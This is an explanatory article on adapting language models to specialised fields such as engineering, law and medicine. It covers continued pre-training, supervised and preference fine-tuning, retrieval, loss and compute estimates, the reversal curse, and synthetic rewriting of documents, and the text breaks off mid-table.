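# Continued Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning of Language Models for Engineering and Other Specialised Fields

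## Adapting a general language model to a technical field

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. General models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are trained on large collections of text covering nearly every subject. Organisations that use them in engineering, medicine, law or technical support often find that this broad knowledge doesn't extend to what specialists know. Some respond by training the model further on the field's own documents, worked examples or experts' judgments. It is less clear than the marketing suggests whether this makes a model better at the decisions professionals make, or mostly better at repeating what is in their manuals.

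### What training changes

A model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Its weights, also called parameters, are the learned numbers it uses to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. Pre-training sets these weights by having the model predict each next token in a text collection. After every batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens more probable. A pre-trained model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant, so developers then train it to follow instructions, as Türkoğlu (2026) explains for engineers in *Large Language Models*.

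The base model is the model an adaptation starts from, whether or not it already follows instructions. Companies outside the big laboratories usually start from an open-weight model, whose weights they can download and train further.

Continued pre-training resumes the original exercise on a field's raw text: manuals, standards, reports, code. Researchers also call it continual, domain-adaptive or mid-training. Chen (2025), in *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge*, writes down the quantity that this training tries to make small:

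$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i}\sum_{k} \log p_\theta\left(x_k^{(i)} \mid x_{<k}^{(i)}\right)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the indexed x for the k-th token of document i, and p for the probability the model assigns to that token given everything before it. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so the passages the model predicts worst contribute most. The formula rewards a model only for continuing the field's documents, and a model can do that well without being able to use them to answer questions.

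Supervised fine-tuning applies the same sum to pairs of a prompt and a desired answer, but counts the error only on the answer's tokens. In *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?*, Tsunokake, Koreeda and colleagues at Hitachi (2026) trained a model on the company's JP1 software, first using the manuals and then 12,305 question-and-answer pairs. Only the 2.1 million answer tokens, out of 10.6 million in the pairs, counted towards the error.

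Preference training uses pairs of a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. The most common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one while keeping the model close to a fixed copy of itself. It suits fields where an expert can easily tell which of two repair plans is sounder but would need an afternoon to write the ideal one.

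In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward based on a score, which might come from a simulator, a checklist or a second model trained to predict human ratings. Türkoğlu cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which received rewards for correct answers in the right format and rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on a competition mathematics test during training. Competition problems each have one checkable answer, but many engineering problems don't, and for those the quality of the score limits what the model can learn.

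Retrieval gives the model relevant documents without changing its weights. When a user asks a question, a search system finds the documents and adds them to the prompt, so the model can use them in its answer. Most working systems combine retrieval with one or more kinds of training.

### Where general models fall short

General language models most plainly lack private knowledge. C3 AI, a business software company, builds on a proprietary "Type System" that is absent from public training data, and Delgoshaie, Vaddi and colleagues (2026) write in *Why C3 AI Fine-Tunes Its Own Models* that even the strongest models "hit a wall" on knowledge they have never seen. According to Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, models using retrieval alone passed 11% of C3's internal coding test. Adding tools and letting the models work in several steps raised the pass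 rate to around 60%, but each response took roughly two minutes. C3 measured these figures on its own test and has its own models to promote. Still, with retrieval alone, the models mostly failed to use documents that were available to them.

Confidentiality can be a reason to adapt a model, in addition to the general model's lack of specialist knowledge. *ChipNeMo* (Liu, Ene and colleagues, 2023), which describes how NVIDIA engineers adapted a model to chip design, cites the security risk of sending unreleased designs to another company's service as one reason for doing so.

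Ordinary words that have a technical meaning in the field cause errors that are harder to notice, because the model has already learned the everyday meaning. The JP1 manuals, for example, define "job" as a technical term, but a general model will answer a question about jobs in the everyday sense. Unfamiliar terms seem to matter less. Liu and colleagues added about 9,000 chip-design terms to their model's token vocabulary, which shortened their tokenized texts by at most 3.3% and made almost no difference to the trained model's accuracy.

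Some facts are public but rare. The boiling point of water appears thousands of times in pre-training data, and the torque setting of a discontinued pump perhaps once. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) gives some idea of how unfamiliar a field can be. It measured the prediction error of RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in masked words. The error was 1.19 on text like RoBERTa's training data and 1.63 on computer science papers. Further training on eight billion tokens of such papers lowered the second figure to 1.34. Extra training on news articles, which were already familiar, brought no improvement. Today's models were trained on far more text than RoBERTa, so published engineering is less unfamiliar to them, and the case for training on it is weaker than the case for training on unpublished material.

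Further training can do harm when a field's rules change. *Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model* (2026) quotes a warning from an audit of Borealis 1, a Norwegian model built on Google's Gemma 3. Part of that model's advantage came from legal rules and thresholds it had memorised. The audit counted confident, correct recall as a pass, but the same behaviour produces confident errors once the legislature amends the rule. An engineering code that is revised poses the same risk. Retrieval is easier to keep current, but someone has to update the documents it searches. In an experiment by Lewis and colleagues that Türkoğlu recounts, a system searching a 2016 copy of Wikipedia named 70% of world leaders correctly for 2016 and 4% for 2018. Replacing the copy changed the answers without retraining the model that wrote them.

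### Recall and decisions

In an invented example, a workshop welds a lifting lug to a 40 mm plate of high-strength steel. Two days later, an inspector finds a crack in the plate, just beside the weld.

"What preheat does this steel need?" is a recall question. The welding procedure lists the minimum temperature for each grade and thickness, so a model only needs to reproduce that number to answer fully.

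An engineer asked about a cracked weld must decide what to change and what that change might damage. Suppose the crack's delayed appearance and its position point to hydrogen, which cracks steel when it meets a hard zone under stress. A higher preheat slows the cooling, which lets hydrogen escape and leaves the zone softer. But this steel got its strength from heat treatment, so too much heat would weaken it, and could also damage a rubber bush 60 mm from the joint. Drier electrodes would reduce the hydrogen without the added heat, if the workshop has an oven to store them in. If the crack had run down the middle of the weld, it would probably have formed while the metal solidified, and more preheat would have been the wrong remedy. Each of these facts could be in a manual, but the engineer also has to know which ones apply here and what follows from them together.

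Factual recall, then, means stating something that the field's documents contain, and a decision task is one that needs facts applied to a case. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *EngIntervene*, a test of 3,229 questions from seven engineering domains, divide the ground more finely. Their four levels run from recognising the parts of a system, through explaining how the parts work together and diagnosing what is wrong, to judging a proposed change. For that last level they give a definition that fits the cracked weld well:

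$$\mathrm{Valid}(\Delta) = \mathrm{Goal}(S, S') \wedge \bigwedge_{c \in C_p} c(S')$$

Δ is the change, S and S′ are the system before and after it, and Cₚ is the set of constraints that must still hold. A change is valid when it reaches its goal and satisfies every constraint in Cₚ. All the conditions must be met, so a remedy that stops the cracking and leaves the bush undamaged but makes the plate too weak for its load is invalid. An answer can therefore look nearly right, and earn most of the marks on a checklist, but be useless to the workshop.

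Recall and decision tasks overlap, because every decision involves recall. Tsunokake and colleagues split answering a support question into three steps: eliciting the relevant facts, reasoning over them to a conclusion, and composing the reply. For example, the JP1 manuals define "job" and "waiting condition", but the reader has to infer from both definitions that a waiting condition can control the order in which jobs run. Training a model to recall more will improve its decisions where it lacked the necessary facts, but will do little where it had the facts and combined them badly.

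### What "reliable" can mean

People who adapt language models usually say they want a more reliable model, which can mean at least three things. One is correctness, which has to be tested separately because readers are easily pleased by an answer's manner. Türkoğlu describes a study by Ouyang and colleagues in which people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of a model more than a hundred times its size. The smaller model also made things up less, but it still added unsupported material 21% of the time on tasks that restricted it to the supplied text. Such false or unsupported statements are called hallucinations.

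A model can also answer the same question differently each time, because models usually choose their tokens with some randomness. Tsunokake and colleagues dealt with this by generating ten answers to each support question and reporting the share that passed. In the DeepSeek example, taking the most common of many answers raised the mathematics score from 77.9% to 86.7%, a gain that was possible only because single attempts disagreed. Turning the randomness off does not solve much, since a model can still quote the previous edition's preheat table every time.

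The third property is awareness of limits. A model with this property flags when a fact may be out of date, when the documents do not cover a case, or when the answer depends on information nobody has given. In the workshop, a good adviser would ask how the electrodes had been stored before recommending anything. Training on confident worked answers gives a model little practice at this, and a test that gives marks only for right answers will not show that the model lacks this skill.

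### From domain-adaptive pre-training to retrained open models

Gururangan and colleagues named domain-adaptive pre-training in 2020 and gave it its first broad test. They further trained RoBERTa on text from four fields, and its scores rose on seven of eight text classification tasks, though some of the gains were smaller than the spread between runs. The largest gain, from 63.0 to 75.4, was on identifying why one computer science paper cites another. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023), in *BloombergGPT*, took the more expensive route of building a financial model of 50 billion parameters from scratch, drawing on a corpus of 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text. Writers often mention it alongside continued pre-training, although it did not start from an existing model. NVIDIA's ChipNeMo, from the same year, started from Meta's Llama 2. Continued pre-training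 of the largest version took an estimated 20,500 GPU hours, against 1.72 million for Llama 2's original pre-training, and the result beat GPT-4 on two of the three uses the team tried. By 2026 companies were doing this to far larger models. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes applying continued pre-training on code, then reinforcement learning, to Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. In August Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, reported how Thomson Reuters had retrained a Qwen model of 397 billion parameters for legal, tax and news work. By then saving money was as strong a motive as adding specialist knowledge. Constantin (2026), in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*, reported that the gross margin of the legal software company Harvey fell from about 50% to minus 50% by June because of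 the cost of AI models. The margin turned positive after Harvey built its own model on Kimi K3.

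## Continued pre-training on a field's documents

Continued pre-training starts with a collection of documents, and in engineering most of them are PDFs. A PDF records where each character sits on the page but usually not whether it belongs to a heading, a table row or a footnote. Extraction software has to guess that from the layout, and its mistakes go into the training text.

### From documents to tokens

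Chen, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Customized Generative AI Agent for Transportation Engineering Practice*, adapted six small models to three US government documents on traffic control and automated vehicles, totalling 1,297 pages. Their script removed headers, footers and page numbers, standardised the encoding and punctuation, and stored each paragraph as a separate record. Without this cleaning, a footer on a thousand pages would become a thousand training examples. The script missed some footnote numbers, and in a sample answer from a trained model, 52 and 53 appear after two of the headings.

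Tables and drawings lose the most information in text extraction. A preheat table flattened into a line of numbers may keep every value but lose the column headings that link each value to a steel grade and thickness. Text extraction recovers at most the labels from a drawing. In *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing*, Pak and Barati Farimani (2026) extracted over 24,000 figures with captions from 1,704 journal articles on additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) and trained the image-processing part of each model on them. All their models then got noticeably worse at tasks such as recognising defects. They suspect the cause was missing captions, forgetting, or their decision to keep the language weights fixed.

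Copyright and licence terms also limit which documents can be collected and how they can be used. Pak and Barati Farimani took only open-access articles, and Gururangan and colleagues trained on papers that copyright kept them from releasing. A firm that has paid for a design standard may be licensed to read it but not to train on it. Old editions are easier to overlook, but a superseded torque value in an archived manual counts as much in training as the current one.

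The software then splits the cleaned text into tokens, using the base model's vocabulary. Developers often build this vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. *Efficient Domain-adaptive Continual Pretraining for the Process Industry in the German Language* (Zhukova, Matt and Gipp, 2025) describes a German model adapted to chemical and pharmaceutical plants. The model splits *Wasserpumpe* (water pump) into *Wasser* and *pumpe*, which preserves the meaning, but part numbers and plant codes tend to break into arbitrary fragments.

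Finally, a program cuts the text into sequences, which were at most 2,048 tokens long in both the transportation and the additive manufacturing studies. The model predicts each token from the earlier tokens in the same sequence. A clause that refers to a table thirty pages back will usually be in a different sequence from the table, so the model isn't trained to use the table to predict the clause.

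### Loss and perplexity

The previous section gave the training objective as a sum over all tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens, N, gives the mean, which developers call the loss and can compare between collections of different sizes:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta\left(x_t \mid x_{<t}\right) \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\mathcal{L}}$$

Perplexity expresses the loss as an effective number of choices. A perplexity of 6 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

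Suppose a welding procedure contains the words "Preheat the plate to 110", and count "110" as one token. The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Probability before training | −log p | Probability after training | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| plate | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| to | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 110 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.16 | 1.83 |
| **Loss (mean)** | | **1.73** | | **1.03** |
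| **Perplexity** | | **5.6** | | **2.8** |

Training has halved the perplexity, but the model still assigns the correct temperature a probability of only 16% and may well prefer a wrong one. The mean loss also gives "the" the same weight as "110", so a model can lower its loss a good deal by learning a manual's stock phrases and very little of its data.

In the transportation study, the loss of the two best models fell from about 2.5 to about 0.1 within a few hundred steps. This means their perplexity fell from 12 to 1.1, so they could reproduce their training text almost word for word. The other four models had losses that fell from about 60 to 30. These cannot be means per token, since guessing uniformly among 250,000 tokens gives a loss of only 12.4. The software probably summed the loss over several batches.

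### Mixing in general text

A model trained only on manuals for a few billion tokens starts to lose other abilities, so most teams add general text to the mix, a practice called replay. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)*, built a Chinese legal model from Baichuan, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. Their 200 GB of training text was 20% legal (statutes, court rulings, contracts, textbooks) and 80% general. They chose this ratio so that the model would learn law and keep its general abilities. Four fifths of the computing is therefore used on text that has little to do with law.

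They don't compare this ratio with any other, and other teams have chosen very different ones. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) describes a mix of 30 billion tokens derived from papers and 20 billion tokens of general educational text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) uses general text at a rate of only 0.1.

Human graders gave LuWen 84.0 out of 100 on questions about which law applies, against 44.0 for a Baichuan model with supervised fine-tuning alone. On deciding cases, the scores were 53.7 and 29.2. Each test had 50 items or fewer. The LuWen system also retrieves statutes from a database, and Wu, Liu and colleagues do not separate the effect of retrieval from that of legal training, so some of the 40-point gap may come from retrieval.

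*How to Train a Real-World Silicon Concierge?* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison, made without access to documents. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 56.9 on a test of business knowledge before any adaptation, 60.4 after fine-tuning alone, and 68.3 after both continued pre-training and fine-tuning. Human professionals scored 70 without their notes.

### Learning rate, passes and stopping

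The adjustment after each batch moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Most teams use a method that also rescales the step for each weight, but they still have to choose η. If η is too low, the model barely learns the new material, and if it is too high, the model forgets more of the old material.

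Published learning rates differ widely. *Continually self-improving AI* reports a peak of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for training on raw text, and *Replay on Demand* (2026) reports a peak of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. The scientific-papers study used a low rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ to limit changes to the base model. A natural approach, from *Diffract* (2026), is to start at the learning rate where the original pre-training ended and lower it to zero. This works only if the base model's developers have disclosed that rate.

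Most recipes lower the learning rate along a curve planned in advance, which requires choosing the length of the run before it starts. The method in *Replay on Demand* instead holds the rate constant until the loss on the new field stops improving in a comparison run without general text, then lowers it. Text changes the weights more when the model trains on it at a high rate than near the end of the run, which is a reason to plan the data mix and the learning rate together, as *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) recommends.

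Training usually makes one pass over a collection of billions of tokens, but small collections need repeated passes. Pak and Barati Farimani made three passes over about 29 million tokens of article text. Zhukova and colleagues trained a model on only 10,000 entries from plant logs, and its score on a search test rose from 30.1 after 20 passes to 33.9 after 80.

The usual way to decide when to stop training is to measure the loss on held-out text. Pak and Barati Farimani held out 5% of their text. When the loss keeps falling on the training text but rises on the held-out text, the model has begun to memorise. *Before the Ticket* (2026) shows this pattern in a supervised fine-tuning run on resolved IT support tickets. In the third pass, the training loss fell to about 0.70 while the validation loss rose to about 1.17, and the software ended the run after three checks without improvement.

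This check is awkward for a single company's manuals. The model can't predict a torque setting that appears only on a held-out page, so the loss on that page mostly measures how well the model has picked up the manuals' style. To measure recall, a team has to test the model with questions about pages used in training. Different measures can also level off at different times. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, adapted Qwen models to German medical text and found that preferences for the models' answers reached 90% of their gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, and scores on medical knowledge did so after 3.5 billion.

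### Estimating the compute

A rule of thumb gives the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

To make a prediction, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token. Calculating the adjustments to the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter for every token.

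The Hitachi model of Tsunokake and colleagues has 72 billion parameters, and the product documents come to 18.3 million tokens, which the model read three times:

$$6 \times (72 \times 10^9) \times (3 \times 18.3 \times 10^6) \approx 2.4 \times 10^{19}$$

The 7-billion-parameter model of Doll and colleagues read 9.5 billion tokens once:

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times (9.5 \times 10^9) \approx 4.0 \times 10^{20}$$

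This agrees with the reported figure. A model a tenth the size needed about 17 times the computing because it read about 170 times as many tokens. So for a company with a few hundred manuals, training on the documents themselves takes little computing, even with a large model.

The rule estimates operations, but companies pay for processor time. The German run took 31 hours on eight of NVIDIA's H100 processors, or about 250 processor-hours. At that speed, the Hitachi documents would need about 15 processor-hours. The actual Hitachi run used 24 H100s for 80 hours, or 1,920 processor-hours. Part of the difference comes from general text, whose files were nine times the size of the product documents, and the total may also include the fine-tuning that followed. Most of the rest probably comes from splitting a 72-billion-parameter model across many processors, which then spend much of their time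 exchanging data. The rule's estimate is therefore best read as a minimum.

### Distance from the original training text

Gururangan and colleagues adapted RoBERTa, a masked-word model of a kind few people would now choose for answering questions. They continued training four versions of it, one each on 7.6 billion tokens of biomedical papers, 8.1 billion of computer science papers, 6.7 billion of news and 2.1 billion of Amazon reviews. Each version trained for 12,500 steps, or roughly one pass through its documents. They then fine-tuned each version on two classification tasks from its own field, using a small added layer to turn the model's output into a category.

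To estimate how much RoBERTa could gain from each field, "Don't Stop Pretraining" compared the field's 10,000 most frequent words with those of text resembling RoBERTa's original training data. News and reviews overlapped strongly with that text, and biomedical and computer science papers much less. Continued pre-training helped least in the fields with the most overlap. Averaged over the two tasks in each field, the gains were about 8 points for computer science, 1.4 for biomedicine, 0.9 for reviews and 0.8 for news.

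However, the pattern is weaker than it looks. The computer science average depends heavily on one test with 139 examples, and RoBERTa already scored around 90 on several of the other tasks, which left little room for improvement.

The control experiment in "Don't Stop Pretraining" is more convincing. It adapted RoBERTa to a field that did not match the task, and scores fell on five of the eight tasks. The largest drop was in spotting partisan news, where training on computer science papers cut the score from 86.6 to 76.4. The gains from training on the matching field therefore did not come simply from more training. Another experiment trained only on each task's own unlabelled texts, for 100 passes, and beat field-wide training on five of the eight tasks.

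### Three engineering cases

Zhukova and colleagues found the same advantage for closely matched text in chemical and pharmaceutical plants, where operators keep shift logs of short entries full of codes, abbreviations and half-sentences. The base model was GBERT, a German masked-word model with fewer than 150 million parameters, small enough to run without a graphics processor. The test covered only search, scoring how high each model ranked the relevant entries for 205 queries over 330,000 documents.

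GBERT scored 18.2 without continued pre-training. One pass over 10.3 GB of German dissertations, patents, Wikipedia articles and regulations took 22 hours on one processor and raised the score to 27.4. The best score, 35.3, came from four and a half hours of training on 10,000 log entries. The team had joined each entry to the most similar passages from other logs and from the public texts, so that the jargon appeared next to text that explained it.

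Then they trained the models for search on about 2.3 million labelled pairs of queries and passages, and most of the advantage disappeared. Plain GBERT reached 58.5 and the best adapted model 59.1, while two other adapted versions scored below plain GBERT. A plant that already has good training data for its task may gain little from continued pre-training.

The transportation study reports much larger gains on a much easier test. Chen, Lei and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small added matrix product while the original weights stay fixed. They needed only a single workstation graphics card. Their main metric, BLEU-4, counts how many runs of one to four consecutive words in a model's output also occur in a reference text. On the domain dataset, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 6.9 to 58.1 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 7.9 to 57.9. The scores of three of the six models hardly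 changed, including Baichuan-7B's, which went from 7.4 to 9.4.

This score measures how closely a model reproduces the reference wording. For example, if the invented rule "Place the first warning sign 500 feet ahead of the work zone" is changed to say 100 feet, the altered sentence scores 73, well above the best model in the study, although a crew that followed it would put the sign in the wrong place. A correct answer in different words might score close to zero. The sample answer with the stray footnote numbers has a related fault. When asked which automated-vehicle programmes the US Postal Service is running "now", the model describes three from a 2020 document as if they were current.

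Pak and Barati Farimani used more computing power for their additive manufacturing study, training on three workstation cards for about 36 hours per stage. They also used LoRA to adapt Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, a Qwen 3 model with 8 billion and Gemma 4 with 31 billion. On 127 multiple-choice questions about printing processes, Gemma 3 rose from about 88% to 93%, a gain of about six questions. The unadapted Gemma 4 scored higher than its adapted versions on the same questions.

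In one of their tests, which is closer to engineering work, the model must predict the depth, length and width of the pool of molten metal from the laser power, scanning speed and material. Gemma 3's error was smallest after training on article text alone, and the later stages on images and worked examples increased it. Articles on printing report many such measurements, so the model may have improved either by memorising values or by learning more about how power and speed affect the pool.

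The models also answered the 127 general questions without the answer options, and another language model graded the replies against a rubric. The Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, which did well at picking the right option, earned only around 15 of 127 points when they had to write the answers themselves. Gemma 4 earned more than 75.

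## Rewriting documents so that the model can recall them

A model that can reproduce a manual almost word for word, as two in the transportation study could, may still answer a question about it incorrectly. It may have learned to produce a torque setting only after the exact words that precede it in the manual. If an engineer asks about the setting in other words, the model may give a wrong value even though the right one is stored in its weights.

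### Invented biographies

This is hard to study with real documents, because a model that answers correctly may have been trained on the same question from the internet. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people. Each person had one biography, which gave six facts, such as their birth date, university and employer, in six sentences that always came in the same order. They trained a small model from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, and then tested it with questions about the other half.

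The model had memorised the biographies, predicting the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. But it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly, and most of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A model five times the size, trained on the biographies 1,350 times, did no better.

Next they changed only the biographies. With five versions per person, each worded differently and with its sentences shuffled, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Accuracy was 41% with different wording alone and 70% with the same six sentences shuffled into five orders.

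To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read each fact from the model's internal activations at different points in a biography. With a single biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. With five shuffled versions, it read all six facts almost perfectly as soon as the person's name had appeared. When the order never changed, the model could predict the employer from everything that came earlier, including the birth date and the university, but a question contains only the name. Shuffling left the name as the only clue that always came first, so the model linked the facts to it. A manual that describes every pump in the same order could cause the same problem.

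Fine-tuning after pre-training did little to improve recall, but mixing questions into pre-training helped. When Allen-Zhu and Li did this for half of the people, accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6%, even with only one biography per person.

These models were trained only on biographies, whereas a company adapts a model whose training data already described most subjects in many ways. That earlier variety probably helps the model recall new documents, since varying the biographies of only some of the people also raised accuracy for the rest. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reuses the biographies and counts it as an advantage that no fact in them can be worked out from the others. The experiments therefore test recall and don't show whether a model could reason with what it recalls.

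### Learning a fact and learning to retrieve it

More recently, in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Pythia-410M, a small model that had already had general pre-training, on invented capitals. They trained the "statement-only" copy on 1,000 capitals written as "The capital of A is B". They trained the "five-form" copy on the same capitals written as statements and in four other forms, including a question and a dialogue. Both copies then learned 1,000 new capitals from the same statements.

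The statement-only copy and the five-form copy could both complete "The capital of X is" for over 99% of the new capitals they were tested on. Jang and colleagues then wrote the request as a list entry, "- Capital of X:", which neither copy had seen. The statement-only copy scored 0.0% and the five-form copy scored 97.7%. The statement-only copy still scored zero after training four times as long on the new capitals.

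The five-form copy had learned something about answering requests that did not depend on the facts it practised on. Early practice on currencies worked nearly as well as practice on capitals, and even practice on wrong capitals raised the average over two unseen forms from 1% to 68%. Jang and colleagues then took the statement-only copy's internal state just before the answer to a list request and replaced it with the state that a plain statement produces. Accuracy rose from zero to 96.3%, so the copy had stored the capitals but could not retrieve them from that form of request.

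When an adapted model fails a question, a team should ask again in the manual's own words before training the model further. However, two request forms that shared no pair of adjacent tokens with the practice forms reached only 17% and 23%. A newer Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 60% on list requests without any practice, so the large models that companies now adapt may need less practice.

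### The reversal problem

More varied wording does not fix every failure of recall. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 phrasings of each that all kept the name and description in the same order. The model produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the training facts put the name first, the model, given the description, assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

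A companion paper in Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* series (2023) likewise found that models trained on the biographies could almost never name a person from the facts, even when the question listed all six facts and the training text included five shuffled versions of each biography. Accuracy improved only when the biographies put some facts before the name.

This happens because text that puts the name first trains the model to predict the facts from the name, but never the name from the facts. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested training methods that overcome this problem and found that they work only if the model has to predict the missing item during training. Even then, the models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries.

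When a supplier recalls a batch of seals, a maintenance team needs to know which pumps use them. A model trained on pump manuals may know which seal each pump takes but be unable to list the pumps that take a given seal. Berglund and colleagues confirmed that models easily reverse a statement when the text containing it is in the prompt. This is an advantage of retrieval.

Training on reversed text can also help a model recall facts in the opposite direction from how they were written. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) used each text twice, once as written and once with the words in reverse order but the names kept whole. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest adding line numbers to important documents. They had seen GPT-4 find the verse before a given Bible verse by writing out the verse number, subtracting one and recalling the text. Engineering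 standards already number their clauses, so extraction software should keep those numbers.

### One sentence, four rewrites

The usual remedy is to have a language model, the generator, rewrite the documents before training. Suppose an invented manual contains the sentence "The P-40 coolant pump takes seal kit K-17, whose rubber has a limit of 120 °C." A generator could turn it into these four training texts:

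| Rewrite | Text | What the model practises |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | For the P-40 coolant pump, order seal kit K-17. The rubber in this kit can stand temperatures up to 120 °C. | Giving the kit and its limit in new words |
| Forward question | Which seal kit does the P-40 take? K-17. | Getting from the pump to the kit |
| Reverse question | Which pump takes seal kit K-17? The P-40. | Getting from the kit to the pump |
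| Two-fact question | Can a P-40 with its standard seal run on coolant at 130 °C? The P-40 takes kit K-17. The rubber in K-17 has a limit of 120 °C. So no. | Stating two facts, then drawing a conclusion |

The reverse question is sound only if no other pump takes K-17. If the P-50 also takes it, the answer is incomplete, and a generator given only this sentence cannot detect this. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes more generally that swapping A and B does not always give a valid inverse. The generator needs the whole parts list to write reverse questions safely.

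Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments support stating both facts before the conclusion, as the two-fact answer does. They took a model that could give people's birth dates almost perfectly and trained it to say whether a person's birth month was an even number. After 10,000 examples, it was right 76% of the time when it answered directly and 94% when it wrote down the month first, compared with 50% for guessing. Another task was to compare two people's university subjects on an invented ranking. After 50,000 examples, direct answers were right 54% of the time, and answers that named the subjects first were right 99.6% of the time. Training on written-out steps did not help the model answer without them.

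### Turning a small collection into a large one

A few hundred manuals need many rewrites, and the methods differ mainly in how they keep the rewrites varied. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) used 265 articles and short books, totalling 1.3 million tokens, and 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions about them. Llama 3 8B answered 39.5% correctly with no special training on the texts and no access to them during the test. Continued pre-training on the raw texts lowered its score.

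Plain paraphrasing, the simplest remedy, applies a few fixed prompts to every document again and again, with some randomness so that the results differ. Yang and colleagues stopped at 38 million tokens because the gains were slowing. They then built EntiGraph, which works as follows:

1. The generator reads a document and lists its important entities, such as people, places and concepts.
2. For a pair or a group of three entities from the list, the generator reads the document again and explains how they are related in it.
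3. The generator repeats step 2 for the other pairs and groups of three, and the model trains on all the explanations, mixed with general text.

A document with 20 entities has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so the variety comes from the list of entities rather than from the generator. EntiGraph turned the 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. After training on them, the model answered 56.2% of the questions correctly without access to the texts. The original model with retrieval did better, at 60.4%, and combining the training with retrieval reached 62.6%.

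It may seem odd that text with no new information helps at all. Yang and colleagues explain it with a simplified model in which a document states some relations directly and implies others through chains. If one passage links A to B and another links B to C, EntiGraph can write out the link between A and C. In their model, accuracy depends on the amount of generated text, t, roughly as follows:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_{k}\mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^{t}\right)$$

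Here p is the share of entity pairs that the documents link directly, and C is the share the model can still gain through chains. Pairs are grouped by how easily their links are found, where μ(k) is the proportion of pairs in group k and aₖ is the chance that one more generated text covers a given pair in that group. As t grows, the sum shrinks towards zero and accuracy levels off at p + C. Rewriting can therefore state what follows from the documents but cannot add facts they lack. EntiGraph also works on one document at a time, so it would not write out a chain that starts in the pump manual and ends in the seal supplier's data sheet.

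In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025), the generator first proposes ways to study a particular document, such as self-testing or drawing analogies, and then carries out each one to produce training text. Question-and-answer pairs are a simpler format. Hitachi used synthetic pairs about its JP1 software, and some of Thomson Reuters' training data is also synthetic.

### A simple method that is hard to beat

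Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, asked whether the elaborate methods were worth the trouble. SPA uses seven fixed prompts, which ask the generator to:

- explain the key concepts
- draw up a mind map
- work out implications
- write questions that need critical thought
- invent a case study
- stage a discussion between two readers
- explain the text as a teacher would

Each prompt runs over the documents repeatedly until it has produced a seventh of the planned tokens. The model then trains on everything together.

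Tang and colleagues compared the methods on three sets of questions. On each set, every method had the same number of training tokens. SQuAD has questions whose answers are phrases in Wikipedia passages. QuALITY has questions about the articles and short books that Yang and colleagues used, and MultiHop-RAG has questions that draw on several articles. The models answered without seeing the texts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and a dash means that Tang and colleagues report no result.

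| Training text | SQuAD (120M tokens) | QuALITY (455M tokens) | MultiHop-RAG (15M tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 39.3 | 60.9 |
| Paraphrases | 86.9 | – | – |
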